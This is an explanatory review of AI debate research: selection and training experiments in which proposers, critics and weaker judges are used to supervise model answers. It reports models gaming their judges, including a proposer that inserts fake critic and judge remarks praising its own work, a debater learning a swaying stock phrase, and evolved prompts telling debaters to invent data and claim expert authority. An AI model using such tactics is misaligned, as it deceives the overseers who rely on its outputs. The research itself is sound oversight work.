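1. For each critique, it favours the rebuttals that leave the solution with the highest scores, and averages those scores.
2. For each solution, it favours the critiques that leave the lowest scores, and averages again.
3. Among the solutions, it favours those with the highest remaining averages.
4. It calculates how often the favoured solutions are actually correct.

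Without rebuttals, the program starts at step 2. At each step, the best-of-n formula for a ranked pool sets how strongly the program favours the top of the ranking. For the critic, the program reverses the ranking, so the most damaging critique comes first. If n is 1, every text in the pool counts equally. The researchers can strengthen the proposer, the critic or both by changing n.

If both players could search without limit, the proposer would pick the solution a that does best against its most damaging critique c, where J is the judge's score:

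max over a of (min over c of J(a, c))

This is the two-step debate of Irving and colleagues with a graded score in place of a yes-or-no verdict.

In an invented example, the proposer has written one wrong solution and one correct one, and the critic has written two critiques of each. The wrong solution looks better at first.

| Judge's score (invented) | No critique | After critique 1 | After critique 2 | Average critic | Best-of-2 critic | Strongest critic |
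|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solution | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Correct solution | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.625 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

If we select by the judge's first impression, we choose the wrong solution. One critique of that solution misses the flaw and leaves its score at 0.80, but the other points out the flaw and lowers the score to 0.30. The correct solution has no flaw to find, so its score drops little under either critique. When we compare scores after critique, the correct solution wins by 0.625 to 0.55 on average and by 0.60 to 0.30 under the strongest critique.

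This can work even if the judge remains inaccurate. Against the average critic, the judge still rates both solutions as more likely right than wrong, so it would approve the wrong one if asked for a verdict. But it rates the correct solution higher, so the proposer chooses correctly.

The example also shows that a stronger critic may not change which solution the proposer chooses. Moving from the average critic to the strongest widens the gap between the solutions from 0.075 to 0.30, but the correct one was already ahead. A stronger critic can also make the choice worse. Suppose a correct solution scores 0.85 after most of its critiques but 0.35 after one that is false and persuasive, while a wrong solution scores about 0.50 after all of its critiques. The proposer would choose the correct solution with an average critic but the wrong one with the strongest.

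### Selecting on the judge's score alone

The main experiment used 28 questions whose answers a program can check, drawn from three sources. LiveCodeBench has competitive programming problems with hidden tests, ARC-AGI-1 is the original set of ARC-AGI grid puzzles, and miniF2F-Lean consists of mathematical statements to prove, with proofs checked by the program Lean. The debater was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker open-weight model. The researchers chose questions that the debater solved in more than 5% but no more than 60% of eight attempts, to leave room for selection to improve the results.

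With no critic, stronger selection made the proposer win more often on the programming problems but lowered its accuracy. This judge exploitation appeared with only 10 to 20 samples. On the ARC-AGI puzzles, the same kind of selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so whether a weak judge's first impression was informative or misleading depended on the task.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a similar problem with a larger set of LiveCodeBench programs. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 programs for each problem and judged them itself. With one program per problem, the judge's approval rate was 20 percentage points higher than the share that passed the hidden tests. When the judge picked its favourite of 16, the difference grew to about 59 points. The share that passed rose only from 27% to 29%, so almost none of the increase in approval reflected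 more correct programs. A judge from the same family with nearly five times as many parameters reduced the difference to 38 points. Selection left accuracy roughly unchanged here, whereas it lowered accuracy in the earlier study, but in both studies the win rate rose even though the solutions were not improving.

### Adding a critique and a rebuttal

Arcadia Alignment then added a critic that was told to argue that the solution was wrong and never concede. The critic generally made the proposer more accurate, even with no selection among its critiques. On the programming problems and the Lean proofs, it lowered the proposer's win rate but raised its accuracy, as one would expect if the critiques exposed solutions that only looked right.

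A rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and the puzzles. On Lean, it lowered accuracy and gave the proposer a larger increase in win rate. The researchers did not establish why. This may be because many disputes about a Lean proof concern whether a named theorem exists in Lean's library or whether a command finishes a step. The researchers prompted the proposer to defend such claims in its rebuttal by giving the theorem's name and form, but the judge could not look these up. On a programming problem, a rebuttal can trace the code on a small input, and the judge can see the code.

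Other studies suggest that the value of a rebuttal depends on the judge and the task. Elasky and colleagues found that removing rebuttals changed few of their judges' verdicts. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, a proposer trained with a rebuttal and the weakened judge became nearly as accurate as one trained with no rebuttal and the standard judge.

Debates with more turns also use more text, so the improvement might have come from extra computation alone. To test this, Arcadia Alignment let the proposer think before answering, with a budget equal to the combined length of the longest critique and rebuttal. The extra thinking improved accuracy on all three tasks, though debate still did better on the programming problems and the puzzles, and worse on Lean. Thinking did not prevent judge exploitation. Accuracy on two of the tasks still fell as the proposer selected harder on the judge's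 score, because longer thinking improves the average solution but doesn't fix the judge's weaknesses.

The judge normally answered without reasoning, which might have exaggerated how much a critic helped. The researchers therefore also let it reason in writing on the programming problems and sampled eight verdicts for each debate. This made the proposer more accurate when there was no critic and changed little otherwise. The critiques, which came from a more capable model than the judge, seem to have helped more than the judge's own reasoning.

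The general pattern held for two other debaters, GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2, and for two other judges. It also held on 30 questions drawn at random from those that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved only sometimes. The results are therefore less likely to come from one unusual pairing of models or from the choice of hard questions, though the samples are small.

### Does the critic have to be optimised too?

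In the original proposal for debate, self-play improves both players together. Arcadia Alignment tested part of this idea by comparing a critic whose critiques all counted equally with one that favoured the most damaging of 10 critiques. On average, this second, stronger critic made no detectable difference to the proposer's accuracy on any of the three tasks. Favouring the best rebuttals made no detectable difference either.

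If this held in general, developers could save a lot of effort by prompting a critic once and training only the proposer. But the result is weak evidence that optimising the critic is useless, for several reasons.

Sampling noise in best-of-n selection grows with n because the result depends more on a few critiques. The five most damaging of the 50 critiques carry about 65% of the weight with best-of-10 and about 88% with best-of-20. On the programming problems with a rebuttal, a stronger critic seemed to help slightly, but the 95% confidence intervals were too wide to tell whether the effect was real.

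The small number of questions makes this worse, since only 10 of the 28 were programming problems. If the effect of a stronger critic had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across questions, the standard error of the average over 10 questions would be about six points, so an improvement of five points would be indistinguishable from noise.

The proposer may also have been under too little pressure for the critic to matter. If a share p of the solutions are correct, even a perfect scoring method would let a best-of-n proposer choose a correct one only with probability

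1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 30%, no critic could raise accuracy above 51% for n = 2. For n = 10, the ceiling is 97%, but an ordinary critic had already brought the proposer close to its maximum on two of the tasks. A stronger critic would help most once the proposer had found wrong solutions that survive ordinary critiques, but selection from 50 solutions rarely found any.

Finally, the critic had no private reasoning step before writing. It often claimed several flaws, retracted them, and only then found a real one, by which point the judge had good reason to distrust it. A critic that could discard its mistaken claims in private might benefit more from selection.

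Results for individual questions suggest that optimisation can help when the critic can find the flaw. A stronger critic improved the proposer's accuracy on five of the 10 programming problems, where the most damaging critiques tended to give a specific input on which the program failed. On another problem, even the strongest critique gave no such input. It listed supposed flaws and worked through examples that, by its own account, the program got right. Favouring the most damaging critiques lowered the proposer's accuracy on that problem.

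One published example is less reassuring than it first appears. The problem asks how many random steps it takes on average to visit every point of a tree with N branches of M points each, starting from the centre. The proposer guessed the formula N × M × (N × M + N − 1), which matched the one sample answer. In a weak critique, a check of the case with two branches of one point each gave 6 steps, in agreement with the formula, and the judge gave the solution 0.59. In a stronger critique, the same check gave 4 steps, which contradicted the formula, and the judge's score fell to 0.

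The correct number is 5. The first step reaches one of the two points. Each attempt to reach the other takes two steps and succeeds half the time, so reaching it takes four more steps on average. The formula gives 6, so the judge was right to reject it, but both critiques contained miscalculations. A confident claim of a mismatch damaged the solution, and the judge apparently did not redo the sum. The same mistake about a correct formula could have produced an equally convincing false counterexample.

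### Averaging critiques and choosing the worst one

A commenter's further analysis of Arcadia Alignment's study helps to explain the null result. Extra critiques can improve selection because averaging over them gives a steadier estimate of how well a solution stands up to criticism, and because searching through them finds the most damaging one. The commenter found that averaging helped a lot, while searching added little except on the programming problems with a rebuttal.

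In the invented example, averaging the two critiques puts the correct solution ahead. But if the judge read only one critique of each solution, chosen at random, the wrong solution would keep its score of 0.80 and win half the time. The experiment used 50 critiques per solution from the "unoptimised" critic, more than a developer would normally generate during training. The critic's success therefore doesn't show that a single critique from a prompted critic would work as well.

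Evidence from training is also divided. *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?* (2026) compared models trained with and without a competing adversary. An early 29% advantage on a robustness test disappeared when the researchers collected more data. An independent judge preferred the competitively trained model's arguments 28 times and the other model's 29 times, with nine ties. When the researchers updated the adversary after every round to make it stronger, the result was 32 to 32. These samples are also small, but the last result makes it less likely that a weak adversary alone explains the lack of benefit. However, Wu et al. (2026) reported in *RLAC* that critics trained alongside a text-generating model worked better than fixed ones.

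The two kinds of evidence need not conflict, since training, unlike selection, might teach a critic to find flaws it would otherwise miss.

### What selection can and cannot predict about training

Arcadia Alignment argues that success under selection is necessary but not sufficient for a debate format to work in training. It notes that selection moved win rates by more than 20 points, far more than a single training step would, and was strong enough to cause judge exploitation. It also cites earlier work by Gao and colleagues, who found that accuracy varies with the optimised score in similar ways under selection and training, but that training goes further along the curve. On this view, whether accuracy is rising or falling is more informative than its level.

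If accuracy falls after selection from 10 samples, longer training against the same judge will probably do no better. A rise in accuracy is weaker evidence, because training could still reverse the gain later. Some of the accuracy curves with a critic were already beginning to bend downwards at the strongest selection. However, a format that fails under selection might still succeed in training, since a trained critic may acquire skills that the original model almost never displays.

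Selection also treats each question separately, whereas in training, a phrase or tactic that wins on one question becomes more likely on all the others. A proposer could therefore learn a habit that fools the judge on every question, such as claiming to have tested its code. Such a habit might give only a small advantage on each question and never stand out among 50 solutions. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot detect this and plan to compare it with full training runs.

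The method is cheap only for short debates. A question with 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique takes about 52,500 calls to the debater, which cost roughly $500 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Judging adds about $3. Rebuttals account for 95% of the calls, so a version without them would cost about $25 if every call cost the same. Another turn with 20 replies to each rebuttal would add a million calls and bring the cost to around $10,000 a question. To limit the expense, the debaters had no private reasoning and the main judge answered with a single word, but both choices make the experiment less like the training it is meant to predict.

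## Teaching a model to win from past debates

Best-of-N sampling and critique-and-refinement leave the debater itself unchanged, so one that needs 16 drafts to find a good argument will need 16 again next time. Training uses the same comparisons to change the model's weights. If the judge prefers one of two arguments for the same answer, the two form a preference pair, and a model trained on thousands of pairs becomes more likely to write the preferred kind of argument on the first try. Training can change a debater's behavior more than selection can, so it is also a harder test of whether debaters that try to win still lead the judge to the truth.

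### Early attempts

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) described an attempt to train debaters by reinforcement learning on QuALITY questions. Earlier models at Anthropic had failed to engage with their opponents over several rounds, so each debate had a single turn and neither side saw the other's argument. A version of Claude 2 wrote an argument for each of the two answers. The judge model gave each answer a logit, a raw score that the model converts into a probability. Each argument's reward was its own answer's logit minus the other answer's. If the judge put 80% on answer A and 20% on answer B, the reward was log(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, for A's argument and −1.39 for B's.

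The debaters' Elo ratings rose with training, and best-of-N sampling raised them further. But the judge did not become clearly more accurate as the debaters grew stronger. Radhakrishnan suspected the models of the time were not capable enough.

Training the judge had a clearer effect. When the judge learned from the correct answers while the debater trained, its accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that learned from the same questions but read no arguments stayed at about 67%. In the first experiments, which used a fixed judge, the debater learned to open its case for a wrong answer by saying that the correct one might look right "at first glance", a phrase that swayed the judge. This stopped being a problem once the judge was trained too, but training it this way requires questions with known answers.

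Khan and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model further on examples to imitate. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on arguments by the human debaters in the New York University study. The model could take in only short texts, so they cut the training stories to fit and tested it on magazine articles. The fine-tuned model was more persuasive than the original but less persuasive than Claude 2.0, and it had trouble following detailed prompts.

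They also tried few-shot learning, which puts example debates in the prompt, with the winner labelled, without changing the model's weights. Claude 2.1's rating was slightly higher with eight examples than with none, but lower with 32. Best-of-8 sampling did much better than either. The examples left out the stories, so they may have shown the model what a winning argument looks like without showing how to find the evidence for one.

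Arnesen and colleagues based their training on preference pairs, which, unlike either trial, give the model a better and a worse argument for the same answer.

### Turning debates into preference pairs

The debater was a version of Llama3-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, adapted to read whole stories. Arnesen and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 2,574 debate speeches. People wrote 564 of them, and GPT-4-Turbo generated the other 2,010 using best-of-32 sampling, in which a preference model picks one of 32 candidates. Training on these picked arguments already gives the debater some of the benefit of selection. The researchers mixed in 1,716 ordinary instructions and responses so that the model would keep its ability to follow instructions.

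They also needed a judge whose confidence they could use as a reward. GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident and agreed with consultants 72% of the time, even before any consultant had trained against it. So they fine-tuned it on the verdicts and confidence ratings of people who had judged 851 debates and 760 consultancies. Perhaps 10% of those verdicts were wrong, but learning from human judgments rather than known correct answers is closer to the situation debate is meant for.

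The model then debated a copy of itself. In each debate, one side was the target, which wrote two alternative speeches at each turn. Its two openings started two versions of the debate, both with the same opening from the opponent. The target then wrote two second speeches in each version, which gave four complete transcripts. A second speech's score was the judge's final confidence in the target's answer, and an opening's score was the average of that confidence over the two transcripts that contained it.

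Suppose the judge's confidence is 0.70 and 0.50 in the two transcripts that follow from one opening, and 0.40 and 0.20 in the two that follow from the other. Each opening's score is the average of its two transcripts, so the openings score 0.60 and 0.30. The debate yields three preference pairs, one comparing the openings and one comparing the second speeches that follow each opening. Both speeches in a pair defend the same answer, so neither has the advantage of an answer that is easier to defend.

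This scoring avoids the main weakness of the dummy reply in best-of-N sampling, because a real opponent has had a chance to respond before the opening is scored. The average of two transcripts is still a rough estimate.

Each of 1,252 questions supplied six pairs, three with the target on each side, for a total of 7,512. After one round of training, the improved model produced another 7,512 pairs. The researchers then went back to the fine-tuned starting model and trained it on both sets.

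### The training objective

The training method was a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without the trial-and-error sampling of ordinary reinforcement learning. For each pair, standard DPO tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

log σ( β [ log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ] )

- x is the prompt, which contains the story, the question, the assigned answer and the debate so far.
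- y_w is the preferred speech and y_l is the rejected one.
- π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training would write speech y, and θ stands for its weights.
- π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under a frozen copy of the model from before this training.
- β sets the penalty for moving away from the frozen copy. Arnesen and colleagues used 0.5.
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability.

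At the start, both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and σ(0) is one half. If training doubles the probability of the preferred speech and halves that of the rejected one, the difference between the logarithms becomes log 4. Multiplying by 0.5 gives log 2, and σ(log 2) is two thirds, so the model now implicitly favours the preferred speech by two to one.

Standard DPO uses only the fact that one speech won. A speech that beat another by 0.60 to 0.30 counts the same as one that won by 0.55 to 0.50, although the narrow win may be noise. Arnesen and colleagues kept the margin by giving the model a target probability for each pair:

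P(y₀ ≻ y₁) = σ( γ [ r(y₀) − r(y₁) ] )

Here y₀ and y₁ are the two speeches, r is the judge's score, and γ sets how strongly a difference in scores affects the target. With γ = 7, the paper's value for debate, scores of 0.60 and 0.30 give a target of 0.89, while scores of 0.55 and 0.50 give 0.59.

The model's own preference, P_θ, is the σ expression from standard DPO with y₀ and y₁ in place of the preferred and rejected speeches. Training minimises the loss

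H( P, P_θ ) − α π_θ(y_w|x)

where H is the cross-entropy, −P log P_θ − (1 − P) log(1 − P_θ), which is smallest when P_θ equals the target. Setting the two equal shows how far training will push. The model matches the target when the difference between the logarithms is (γ/β) times the difference in scores, or 14 times with these settings. For a score difference of 0.05, that means making the better speech about twice as likely relative to the other as it was before. For a difference of 0.30, it means about 67 times. Standard DPO has no such stopping point.

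The last term, with α at 0.005, rewards the model for giving the preferred speech a high probability. Without it, the model could satisfy the objective by making both speeches less likely, provided the rejected one fell further. (The published formula has a plus sign before this term, which would have the opposite of the effect the paper describes.)

The researchers also tried using either the logarithm of the judge's confidence or its log-odds as the score. After one round of training, these models won 67% and 71% of their debates against a model trained with standard DPO, but only 41% and 42% against the model that used plain confidence. Log-odds heavily reward making a convinced judge even surer, since moving from 0.90 to 0.99 counts for more than moving from 0.50 to 0.90. Plain confidence gives the larger reward to speeches that win over an undecided judge.

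### How training affected wins and accuracy

Arnesen and colleagues used 433 questions to test versions of the model saved at different points in training. The fine-tuned starting model won 31% of its debates against the average debater in the sample, and the fully trained model won 67%. The fully trained model won 82.5% of the debates between the two. The judge sided with the starting consultant 36% of the time and with the fully trained one 52%, although the paper elsewhere gives the second figure as 50%.

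In self-play, the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points from the starting model to the fully trained one (p < 10⁻⁶), but it did not rise reliably under any form of consultancy. The table gives accuracy averaged over all saved versions of the model. A question counts as easier if the starting model chose the correct answer when allowed to pick which side to defend. It chose correctly 66% of the time.

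| Format | All questions (%) | Easier questions (%) | Harder questions (%) | Effect of training on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 77 | 82.5 | 65.7 | +4 points |
| Double consultancy | 75 | 82.2 | 62.0 | No clear change |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72 | 79.2 | 59.3 | No clear change |
| Single consultancy | 68 | 73.5 | 56.7 | No clear change |

The link between debating skill and accuracy held on both harder and easier questions. This matters because debate would be of little use if it helped only with questions the debaters could already answer.

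The four-point gain is small compared with the increase in persuasiveness. But it is better evidence than Khan and colleagues' tournament that optimising for wins helps the judge, because the debaters that produced it were all versions of a single model that the researchers had rewarded for winning.

The result also casts doubt on Radhakrishnan's explanation for finding no such link, since an 8-billion-parameter model was capable enough to show one. The number of turns cannot explain the difference either, because Arnesen and colleagues trained separate models for one-turn debates and still found that accuracy rose with skill. The two studies also used different judges, training methods and debaters, and nobody has tested which of these caused the different results.

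By the end of training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than the starting model did. Consultants quoted 70% fewer, though that change was barely statistically significant. Of what the final consultant quoted in its second speech, 98% had already appeared in its first.

The researchers then had GPT-4o judge the same speeches without fine-tuning it for the task. Debaters' win rates under GPT-4o correlated almost perfectly with those under the original judge (0.98). For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that some of what they had learned appealed mainly to the judge they trained against. Arnesen and colleagues think such tactics work less well in debate because an opponent makes unsupported claims easier to spot.

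In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael, a co-author, pointed out that this work makes the supervisor more accurate but doesn't yet achieve the goal of using the supervisor's verdicts to make the models themselves more accurate. Later experiments try to do this by applying reinforcement learning to solutions the model proposes. Michael also noted that researchers don't yet know how a judge should choose between two wrong answers to push the model in the right direction.

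### Whether the judge needs rebuttals

The consultancy formats differ from debate by one feature at a time, so comparing results across the formats shows which features account for debate's nine-point lead over single consultancy.

Moving from single to ensembled consultancy added four points. The judge still reads one side at a time, but averaging its two verdicts cancels any general tendency to believe or distrust consultants. Suppose it gives answer A an 80% probability after reading the consultant for A, and answer B a 60% probability after reading the consultant for B. Taken separately, the two verdicts favor different answers, so one must be wrong. The ensemble averages the two probabilities for A, 80% and 40%, to get 60%, and so chooses A, which had the stronger case.

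Reading both cases together, as in double consultancy, added another three points. Debate, where the speakers can also read and answer each other, differs from double consultancy by only two points.

Even those two points may not come from rebuttal. In one-turn debates, neither side has seen the other's case, so they can't rebut it directly, yet the judge was as accurate as in two-turn debates. The judge also reads one speech from each side in both one-turn debate and one-turn double consultancy, which differ only in how the speakers were trained. At the start of training, the judge was equally accurate with both. In the second half of training, it was more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant, and the difference was statistically significant except against the final consultant. Having an opponent seems to have helped mainly because training against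 one produced better speeches, and less because debaters exposed mistakes during the debate.

This finding is awkward for the original argument for debate, that the truth wins because lies are easy to refute. Arnesen and colleagues suggested that the debaters may not have been meaningfully refuting each other, or that the judge may have gained nothing from reading their refutations. One of their published debates, about why a family in a story is travelling through space, shows how both could be true. Each debater replies by claiming that the other has misinterpreted a quotation, and a judge who has not read the story has little basis for choosing between these accusations.

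A larger model might write more decisive rebuttals. The finding may also hold only for debates about hidden texts, where a well-chosen quotation can answer the question by itself.

### Preferences without a separate judge

Other researchers have built preference pairs without a separate judge. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) used 742 problems to compare two ways of making DPO pairs from discussions among several models. The first method marked the answer most models gave as the preferred one. These majority answers were right 68.0% of the time, and minority answers 28.1%. The second method marked the answers in which the models had more confidence as preferred. It separated right from wrong answers less well, since the more confident answers were right 51.5% of the time and the less confident ones 33.2%.

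Majority pairs reflect correctness more closely than a judge's preferences between arguments do, but they reinforce any mistake that most of the models share. They also wouldn't help in QuALITY debates, where the two sides always disagree.

In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a version of Google's Gemma 4 judged its own arguments. It wrote eight answers to each prompt for a moral argument and compared all 28 pairs, reading each pair in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the comparison counted as a tie. Its overall preferences then served as the training reward. According to the paper's full title, this training made models "decisive but pliable".

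### Evolving strategies instead of changing weights

A developer can also optimise the instructions a debater receives. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, 2025) used an evolutionary algorithm, DebateQD, to improve debate strategies written as short prompts. DebateQD is a quality-diversity algorithm, which keeps several distinct kinds of solution instead of converging on one. The debaters, the judge and the model that rewrote the strategies all came from the Qwen2.5 family, and their weights never changed.

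The starting population had 35 strategies, five in each of seven families: rationality, social proof, authority, liking, emotional appeal, deception and inept persuasion. One rationality prompt was "You use logical deduction to win debates", and one deception prompt was "You invent data". The algorithm then repeated four steps for 20 generations:

1. The strategies meet in a tournament of QuALITY debates. In each match, a strategy defends both the right and the wrong answer, speaking first and second with each.
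2. The results give every strategy an Elo rating.
3. The lower-rated half of each family drops out. The inept family loses its better half instead, so that it stays bad and serves as a check on the method.
4. A language model writes new strategies for each family, using the survivors as inspiration.

To compare selection for persuasion with selection for truth, the researchers kept the debates the same and changed what the ratings measured. In selection for persuasion, a strategy's rating rises when it wins. In selection for truth, two strategies still argue opposite sides, but they form a team that succeeds when the judge picks the correct answer. The Elo formula then predicts the team's success by treating the question as the opponent and its difficulty as the opponent's rating.

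The algorithm found better strategies than a model that wrote the same number from random examples without using any results. Leaving out the deliberately inept family, the evolved strategies had an average rating of 544, compared with 412 for the model's strategies. In one condition, a strategy's rating also correlated strongly (0.892) with judge accuracy on new questions. But that correlation includes the inept family, so part of it reflects only the difference between competent and hopeless debaters.

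The main measure was the generalisation gap, which is the judge's accuracy on the questions used for selection minus its accuracy on new ones. If the judge is right on 80% of the first set and 68% of the second, the gap is 12 points, which suggests that the strategies fit the questions they evolved on. The table shows the average gap for the 15 highest-rated strategies in each condition, with persuasion first and truth second in each cell.

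| Questions in each set | 7B model | 32B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.3 / 11.7 | 1.5 / 3.3 | −7.1 / 2.6 |
| 5 | −2.8 / 4.7 | −1.9 / 0.0 | −2.3 / −6.0 |
| 10 | −1.1 / 4.8 | 0.0 / 2.5 | −0.7 / 2.3 |
| 100 | −0.4 / 0.2 | −0.3 / −1.9 | −0.4 / 2.8 |

Selecting for persuasion produced the smaller gap in 10 of the 12 conditions. The largest difference, 13.9 points, came from the smallest model with three questions. Reedi and colleagues concluded that competition teaches reasoning that transfers better to new questions, because a debater has to give reasons that convince a sceptical judge.

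A simpler explanation is that selection for truth uses the correct answers to the training questions, so with only three questions, a team can rank highly because it happens to suit them. Selection for persuasion never uses the answers, and every strategy has to defend both sides. It is therefore unlikely to inflate accuracy on the training questions, and its gap should be near zero whether or not the strategies reason well.

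Accuracy on new questions is therefore the more useful comparison. The researchers report that persuasion often matched or beat truth on this measure, which is notable because persuasion needs no answer key. But the largest differences have little evidence behind them. A negative gap of seven points with three questions mostly means that the new questions were easier. The researchers computed the confidence intervals by resampling the 15 strategies but not the questions, so the intervals don't account for chance in which questions were drawn. With 100 questions, truth had the lower gap for one of the three models, and the difference for the smallest model was under a point.

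Longer optimisation may favour deception. In a run with the 7B model and 100 questions, the rationality family was strongest for most of the 20 generations, but the deception family overtook it in the last two. By then, typical deception prompts told the debater to present itself as the leading authority on the topic and to stress an overwhelming consensus among experts. The published prompts contain no quotation check like the one in earlier QuALITY debates, and its absence may have made deception easier. Reedi and colleagues advised against optimising for persuasion alone and proposed combining it with selection for truth wherever correct answers are available.

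## Reinforcement learning with an opposing critic and a weaker judge

To train a model to give more correct answers, developers have to reward it for solutions it writes itself, and the judge's mistakes then become part of the reward. Kenton and colleagues trained a Google DeepMind model this way in experiments published in August 2026. An opposing critic made the proposer exploit the judge less and write more accurate solutions, but only after the researchers limited how much the critic could write.

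### The task and the players

The model in training was of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model whose weights stayed fixed. The mathematics problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students, and the researchers kept half of them for testing. The judge solved 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below this level but soon overtook the judge, so a weaker model was supervising a stronger one for most of the experiment.

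The proposer's reward was the share of the judge's eight votes that its solution won. In runs with a critic, the judge read a critique before voting, and the critic received the remaining share as its reward. In one comparison run, a program instead rewarded the proposer for matching the correct answer, which gave an approximate upper limit on the other methods' performance. In the other runs, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure results.

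Both players could reason privately at any length, and the judge saw only the finished text. Solutions had no word limit, but critiques and rebuttals could run to at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and the reward fell in proportion to any excess.

The researchers instructed the judge to ignore persuasive language, to expect the critic to look for flaws even in a correct solution, and to vote only on whether the final answer was correct. They acknowledged that this last rule makes judging harder. Even if the critic finds a real gap in the reasoning, the answer may still be right, so the judge may have to solve the problem itself before voting. In the original proposal for debate, the players narrow their dispute until one easy check settles it, but here the judge could make that check and still not know whether the final answer was correct.

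### Training one model in both roles

The proposer and the critic were the same model with different prompts, and training in either role updated the same weights. For each problem, a program picked one turn at random to train. If it picked the critique, the model wrote one solution and several critiques of it, and the judge voted on each critique separately. Only the critiques affected the weights. If it picked the solution, the model wrote several solutions and one critique of each.

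Suppose the model writes three critiques of one solution, and the proposer then gets seven, four and one of the eight votes. The critiques earn rewards of 0.125, 0.5 and 0.875. Because the solution is the same, any difference in reward comes from the critiques or from chance in the voting, and training can favour the critique that left the proposer with the fewest votes.

About half of each batch trained the proposer and the rest trained the critic. The researchers also cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a quarter of its usual value to keep training stable with two players. For both reasons, the proposer took longer to reach its best accuracy than it did without a critic. The two roles shared weights, which may also have let one interfere with the other, but separate models would have needed twice the memory.

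In self-play, the win rate is a poor measure of progress because it can stay level while both players improve. The researchers therefore matched proposers and critics from slightly different points in training. Later proposers beat the same critic more often until about 40% of the way through training, and later critics beat the same proposer more often until about 25%. After that, neither improved consistently. The players also showed no clear sign of cycling, in which each new tactic beats the last but loses to an older one.

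### Measuring how reliable the judge is

To find out whether the players were exploiting the judge, the researchers compared its votes with the correct answers. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines four counts:

- TP, the correct solutions that the judge accepted
- TN, the wrong solutions that it rejected
- FP, the wrong solutions that it accepted
- FN, the correct solutions that it rejected

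MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √( (TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN) )

A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose votes are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A lenient judge accepts 65 of the correct solutions but rejects only 10 of the 30 wrong ones. A stricter judge accepts 55 and rejects 20. Both judges are right 75 times, but the lenient judge's MCC is 0.34 and the stricter judge's is 0.43.

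MCC falls if a proposer gets wrong solutions accepted or a critic gets correct ones rejected, so it suits debate, where either player may exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues counted a fall in MCC during training as reward hacking.

### What the proposer learned without a critic

Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell. Accuracy on the test problems reached 72.6% and then declined. The proposer had learned to write in an authoritative tone, take shortcuts and sometimes declare that the problem was flawed. It also wrote comments in its solutions as if it were the judge or the critic. About 90% of solutions contained these comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by the 60% mark.

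In one published example, a boss puts nine letters, in order, on top of a secretary's pile during the day. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. At lunch, the secretary mentions that letter 8 has been typed, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the remaining letters. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would always come first after lunch. Each of the other seven letters is then either in the pile or not, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders.

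But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it after the secretary has typed some of the others. If k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can go in any of k + 1 places or be finished already, so there are k + 2 possible orders. Adding these up over every pile gives 704. The proposer's solution included remarks written as if they came from the critic, who called the logic sound, and the judge, who called it clean, although no critic took part. In the published vote, the real judge repeated the proposer's reasoning and accepted the answer.

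The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training and became more superficial. Since the judge's weights were fixed, the change must have come from the solutions it was reading.

### What changed with a critic

With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer and the proposer's reward rose less. Accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed close to it.

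| Source of the proposer's reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on test problems (%) | After the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 3 | 72.6 | Fell |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7 | Held |
| Correct answers | 1 | 77.3 | Levelled off |

These peaks give the share of the performance gap that debate recovered:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

This 45% is a ratio of two small differences, so it is less certain than it looks. The ceiling comes from a single run, whose peak has a 95% interval that extends down to 75.85%. If the true ceiling were that low, the critic would have recovered about two-thirds of the gap.

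The researchers estimated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledged that this is overconfident. They counted several attempts at the same problem as independent evidence, although attempts at an easy problem are more likely to be correct than attempts at a hard one.

The researchers considered the lasting accuracy more important than the extra two points because a developer without an answer key would see the reward rising and have no way of knowing when to stop. The peaks in the table are visible only because the researchers had the correct answers. Training for too long made the model worse without a critic, but with one it did little except use more computing time.

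The critic won votes in two main ways. It often convinced the judge by pointing out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify. It also complained about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether a number had to be real, which occasionally won it a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority.

In a debate with a 100-word limit, the proposer calculated the smallest value of an expression from a boundary case. The critic replied that no numbers satisfying the conditions could reach that boundary, and the judge checked this and rejected the solution. In another debate, the critic claimed that a correct solution contradicted itself over the definition of a geometric sequence. The judge checked the algebra and accepted the solution.

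### Why tricks spread more easily than mathematics

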